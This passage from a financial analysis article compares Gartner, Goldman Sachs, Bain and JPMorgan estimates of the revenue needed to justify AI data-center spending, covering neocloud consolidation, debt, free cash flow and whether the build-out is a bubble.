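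In its press release on the study, which Gibson reproduces at length, Gartner predicts that providers with significant AI infrastructure will earn "less than half" of AI revenue. Hong, writing about the same study, reports that companies will book no more than 30% of AI revenue against the underlying investments. The figures can both be right, because the first is the share earned by companies that own infrastructure and the second is the share that goes toward paying for data centers. Microsoft, for example, owns data centers and earns all the revenue from its Copilot assistant, but some of that revenue has to pay the people who write and sell the software.

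The 30% also fits Gartner's spending forecast. The July 2026 edition implies that customers will spend about $11.6 trillion on AI outside infrastructure from 2025 through 2030. Thirty percent of that is $3.5 trillion, almost exactly the revenue Gartner attributes to data centers. Hong gives total AI revenue as $4.4 trillion "by 2030", which is probably the figure for 2030 alone. If it covered all six years, 30% would be only $1.3 trillion.

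### The neoclouds

Gartner predicts that cost pressure and the lack of a distinctive business model will force over 80% of neoclouds to stop operating independently by 2030. Neoclouds have little income besides what they earn from renting out computing capacity, whereas hyperscalers can also support their data centers with income from advertising, shopping or office software.

According to Gibson, Gartner expects spending on rented AI computing to rise from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030. If this spending grows at a constant rate, it will total about $460 billion over those four years, while AI providers invest $6 trillion. Sommer says this growth is too slow for most companies that rent out AI computing to recover their investment before the current generation of chips needs replacing.

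The prediction is weaker than it sounds. It includes neoclouds that stop operating independently because a larger company buys them, so Gartner isn't predicting that 80% will go bankrupt. Gartner's forecast for rented computing is also probably either too low or missing the large contracts that neoclouds depend on.

### Goldman Sachs, Bain and JPMorgan

Other firms have made similar calculations, but they cover different companies and years.

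| Estimate | Spending it covers | Standard | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, September 2026 | $7.5 trillion by AI providers worldwide, 2025 to 2030 | 12% return | $8.5 trillion through 2030 |
| Goldman Sachs, September 2026 | $1.73 trillion by six US companies, 2026 and 2027 | 15% return | $1.42 trillion from 2028 through 2030 |
| JPMorgan, late 2025 | AI investment through 2030 | 10% return | $650 billion a year, indefinitely |
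| Bain, September 2025 | About $500 billion a year by 2030 | Enough revenue to fund construction at a profit | $2 trillion a year by 2030 |

Goldman's six companies are Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. Its calculation is the easiest to follow because the Chinese article *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元，回报要达到什么水平才算合理？* describes the assumptions in detail. Goldman assumes that 70% of the money buys servers, chips and network equipment that last five years, and 30% buys land and buildings that last 15. Each gigawatt of capacity costs $42 billion to build and about $0.84 billion a year to run.

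| Step | $ billion a year |
|---|---|
| Profit after tax (15% of $863 billion) | 130 |
| Profit before tax | 164 |
| Value that equipment and buildings lose | 276 |
| Running costs | 34 |
| Revenue needed | 474 |

Three years at $474 billion a year come to $1.42 trillion. The companies need about $0.9 trillion in revenue over that period to break even and $1.9 trillion to earn 30%. 界面's *高盛：美国AI巨头未来需实现3000亿美元年AI收入才能覆盖巨额投资* (2026) reports that Goldman's Ryan Hammond, in a separate note, put break-even at about $300 billion a year, which matches the $0.9 trillion figure over three years.

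The profit in the first row is less than 15% of the full $1.73 trillion because Goldman applies the rate to $863 billion, the companies' average spending per year. This is partly reasonable, since assets lose value and the average amount tied up in them over their lives is about half their price. But most of the equipment will still be fairly new in 2028. Applying 15% to the full amount would raise the revenue needed to about $1.9 trillion. Keeping Goldman's profit target but assuming that servers and chips last only three years would raise it to about the same level.

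The cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google had a combined backlog of $1.69 trillion in signed contracts in the second quarter of 2026, 152% more than a year earlier. Goldman calculates that the three need about $1 trillion of revenue from 2028 through 2030 to justify their 2026 and 2027 investments, which is equal to 59% of the backlog. The share is 40% for Microsoft, 68% for Amazon and 78% for Google.

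The comparison is encouraging, but it makes the revenue outlook look better than it is. The companies will deliver some of those services before 2028, and some from data centers they built before 2026. The backlog also includes commitments unrelated to cloud computing, as 赵 notes, and much of it comes from a few AI developers that can pay only if investors keep funding them.

More importantly, Goldman's calculation excludes the $4.14 trillion it expects the six companies to spend from 2028 through 2030, which is more than twice the amount it examined. On the same assumptions, that spending would require roughly another $1 trillion of revenue a year once the new assets were in use. Gartner's calculation includes those years, which explains most of the apparent disagreement between the two.

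Bain, a consulting firm, used a different standard, under which companies would invest a quarter of their revenue. Yearly capital spending of $500 billion would therefore require $2 trillion of yearly revenue, and Bain expected revenue to fall $800 billion short. The $500 billion figure is already out of date, because the four largest hyperscalers plan to invest up to $740 billion in 2026. According to Software Strategies Blog, Bain's 2026 report describes an AI market of $6 trillion a year in 2031.

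JPMorgan's figure of $650 billion a year also predates the latest increases in spending plans. It is lower than Bain's mainly because JPMorgan calculated the revenue needed for a modest return on the investment, while Bain calculated how much revenue could support continued construction.

### Revenue takes time to arrive

The most common defense of the spending is that data centers earn nothing until they open. Dubach estimates the delay at 18 to 24 months, so revenue in 2028 is the right comparison for capital spending in 2026. His count of well-documented AI revenue in May 2026 was $63 billion, or 9% of the hyperscalers' planned spending for the year. By the same measure, revenue peaked at about 28% of capital spending during the 1990s telecommunications boom.

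Dubach thinks documented revenue could reach $250 billion by 2028, or 36% of the 2026 spending, if it keeps growing at recent rates. His starting figure of $63 billion excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, so actual revenue was higher.

Results from earlier construction support this defense. According to 金融界's *高盛测算AI算力豪赌* (2026), investors have concluded that the hyperscalers' spending from 2023 through 2025 can earn good returns, perhaps better than they expected. Amazon says its servers and network equipment pay for themselves in about three years and last five or six.

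But those returns come from a period of shortage. 金融界 reports that customers now pay significantly more for computing than the long-term price Goldman assumes. If the new data centers end the shortage, they will probably earn less than the old ones did. The evidence on prices is mixed so far. 张 reports that the three big cloud companies have raised prices for several services, while 赵 sees signs of downward pressure.

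### Revenue has grown fast

Growth since the start of 2026 has been faster than most forecasters expected. In the third quarter, Amazon, Microsoft and Google were selling cloud services, including ordinary computing and storage, at an annual rate of about $450 billion. Goldman's requirement for these three companies comes to about $333 billion a year in new revenue. To add that much, their cloud sales would have to rise by about three-quarters, which would take around 18 months at the recent growth rate of 45% a year.

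The investments of 2026 and 2027 could meet Goldman's standard even if growth slowed considerably. 钛媒体's *AI算力投资年化ROIC达15%？* reports that Goldman expects good overall returns on companies' AI investments over the next 18 months. Morgan Stanley is more optimistic. According to 赵, it assumes that a gigawatt of rented AI computing brings in $22.9 billion a year, about twice the $11.6 billion needed to meet Goldman's standard.

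The amount of revenue needed keeps rising, though. Since the start of 2026, analysts have raised their forecasts of five hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026 and 2027 by 66%, to $1.89 trillion. Anthropic's revenue growth has already slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and few companies could sustain even the lower rate until 2030.

Higher sales can also raise capital spending if each new customer needs more servers. In that case, the gap between revenue and spending closes only if each server earns more than it costs. Software Strategies Blog makes this point about all the estimates it compares.

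AI companies earn nothing directly from much of the current use. In May 2026, Goldman Sachs wrote in *Will the Corporate Investment in AI Pay Off?* that most consumers were using free versions of AI products. It also said that chip makers were earning record profits while most other companies in AI had yet to make money, a situation it considered unsustainable.

### Other income and in-house use

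Hyperscalers can afford to wait for returns on AI because they have other profitable businesses, which Gartner agrees could "plausibly sustain AI investments for years". That income can help a company survive a bad investment, but it doesn't make the investment profitable. Amazon, for example, would still lose money on an empty data center even if its shopping business paid for it.

A better argument is that companies use much of the computing themselves and can earn money from it without customers paying for AI. Meta, for example, uses it to choose advertisements. 张 describes advertising as the most mature way for Meta, Alphabet and Amazon to earn money from consumer AI. Gartner's study counts "enterprise and consumer AI revenue", which may leave out most of this income.

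Meta accounts for $309 billion of the spending in Goldman's calculation. If it needs revenue in proportion to that share, better advertising and new products must bring in about $85 billion a year from 2028 through 2030. AI may already be bringing in some of that revenue, but outsiders cannot tell because advertisers don't say how much they would have spent without it.

In October 2025, Goldman estimated that AI's productivity gains would generate income for owners of capital in the US worth $8 trillion in today's money, and plausibly between $5 trillion and $19 trillion, according to Fortune's *AI bubble will unlock an $8 trillion opportunity* (2025). But AI could be very good for the economy and still be a bad investment for the companies that built the data centers. A bank that saves money by using AI, for example, keeps most of the saving unless its AI suppliers can charge more.

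### Commitments, cash and debt

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total covers data centers, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items.

赵 notes that Goldman's calculation leaves out about $3 trillion of commitments that are not yet on companies' balance sheets. This understates the revenue needed by companies that lease. If Microsoft leases a data center instead of building one, its capital spending falls and it appears to need less revenue, but it still has to pay rent. Adding the full $3 trillion to capital spending would count some purchases twice, however, because forecasts of future spending already include them.

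The construction is also using up the companies' cash. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital spending. Rijo reports that Alphabet's was negative $9.1 billion in the third quarter, even though it made a profit of $26.2 billion. This is possible because a company pays for a server at once but spreads the cost over several years when it calculates profit. In April, Dubach still expected in *AI Capex Arms Race* that Alphabet would have about $8 billion of free cash flow for the year. The Next Web reports that Meta's free cash flow has also turned negative.

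Companies therefore borrow more. Goldman counted $182 billion of new data center debt in 2025, according to the news summary *FOMO has proven a stronger incentive than poor stock performance*. Dubach reports that analysts expect roughly $1.5 trillion of AI-related borrowing in total. investingLive's *AI infrastructure spend on track to rival world's largest economies, Goldman says* (2026) describes a shift toward private lenders and investors, which makes it harder for outsiders to see who would bear any losses.

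Debt is riskiest for companies with no other income. Suppose the invented neocloud, with its $120 million data center and $30 million a year in rental income, borrowed $80 million of the cost at 10% interest, to be repaid over five years. In the first year it owes $8 million of interest and $16 million of principal, which leaves $6 million for electricity, staff and its owners. If rents fall by a fifth, the loan payments take all of its income and it can't pay its electricity bill. A hyperscaler that lost the same rent would report weaker earnings, but it could pay its bills with income from its other businesses.

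### Is it a bubble?

Whether AI revenue can pay for the spending depends mostly on construction that has not happened yet. People usually call a boom a bubble when prices or investment rise far beyond what future earnings can justify. The evidence for a bubble is weak for 2026 and 2027 because customers have already booked much of the capacity. It is stronger for 2028 through 2030, when the hyperscalers would need to add far more revenue than they have added so far.

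The argument that AI investment is too small a share of the economy to be a bubble is now much weaker. In October 2025, Goldman wrote that AI investment was below 1% of US GDP, while earlier technology booms had reached 2% to 5%. Open Magazine's *The $1 Trillion AI Bet* (2026) reports that Goldman now expects 1.8% in 2026, 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% by 2028. The newer figures may cover more kinds of investment, but from 2027 they fall within the range of the earlier booms. Some of those booms ruined the investors who funded them but left behind useful railways and cables.

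Gartner's view has become more pessimistic. In October 2025, Gartner (2025) said that the supply of agentic AI products far exceeded demand, and predicted a market correction. It expected AI companies with little to distinguish them to lose out to established companies with plenty of capital. Around then, Sommer argued that such a consolidation didn't necessarily mean there was a bubble, according to Fierce Network's *The great agentic AI consolidation is about to begin*. The 2026 study suggests that the established companies could lose money too.

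People inside the industry also disagree. 张 reports that SpaceX told a Goldman conference its AI computing currently pays for itself in about a year. In October its chief executive, Elon Musk, warned of "stranded compute", according to EconoTimes' *Gartner Sees at Least $4.9 Trillion Gap in AI Revenue* (2026).

### What a cut would do to the forecast

Gartner sent its clients a forecast of $4.05 trillion of AI spending in 2027 less than a month after sending them the study with the prediction that much of the investment will not earn an adequate return. Both can be right only if companies keep building anyway, and Gartner expects them to. In a note to its July forecast, Gartner says hyperscalers keep buying servers despite higher prices because they believe AI models will continue to improve through 2030.

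If the builders decided to spend less, the forecast would fall quickly. In May, Gartner said that vendors would drive spending on infrastructure, which it expected to stay above 45% of the total for several years. The table shows the estimated effect in 2027, assuming that AI phones and PCs account for about $600 billion of that year's infrastructure spending. Subtracting those devices and rented computing leaves about $1.72 trillion for servers, chips and network equipment.

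| Spending on servers, chips and network equipment in 2027 | Total AI spending | Growth over 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| As Gartner forecasts | $4.05 trillion | 47.5% |
| Same as in 2026 | $3.31 trillion | 21% |
| Half of the 2026 level | $2.82 trillion | 3% |

The forecast would be badly wrong even if builders kept spending as much as in 2026, because more than half of the expected growth would disappear. Double counting makes any fall in spending look larger, since every chip that a server maker doesn't buy can reduce Gartner's total twice.

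Gartner's total would still rise slightly if spending on data center equipment halved but spending on software, services and devices grew as forecast. That growth might be slower than forecast, because AI developers that lost their funding would have to raise prices or close. But much of it comes from vendors adding AI to products that people already buy, which they could keep doing with fewer new data centers.

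A cut would also improve the returns on equipment already in place. With less new capacity, owners could charge higher rents for longer and would have less reason to replace old chips. The write-downs it warns of are therefore most likely if spending keeps rising as Gartner forecasts. Analysts' consensus forecast for capital spending by US hyperscalers in 2027 is $1.1 trillion, up from about $800 billion in 2026, and 界面 reports that Goldman thinks the actual figure could be higher.
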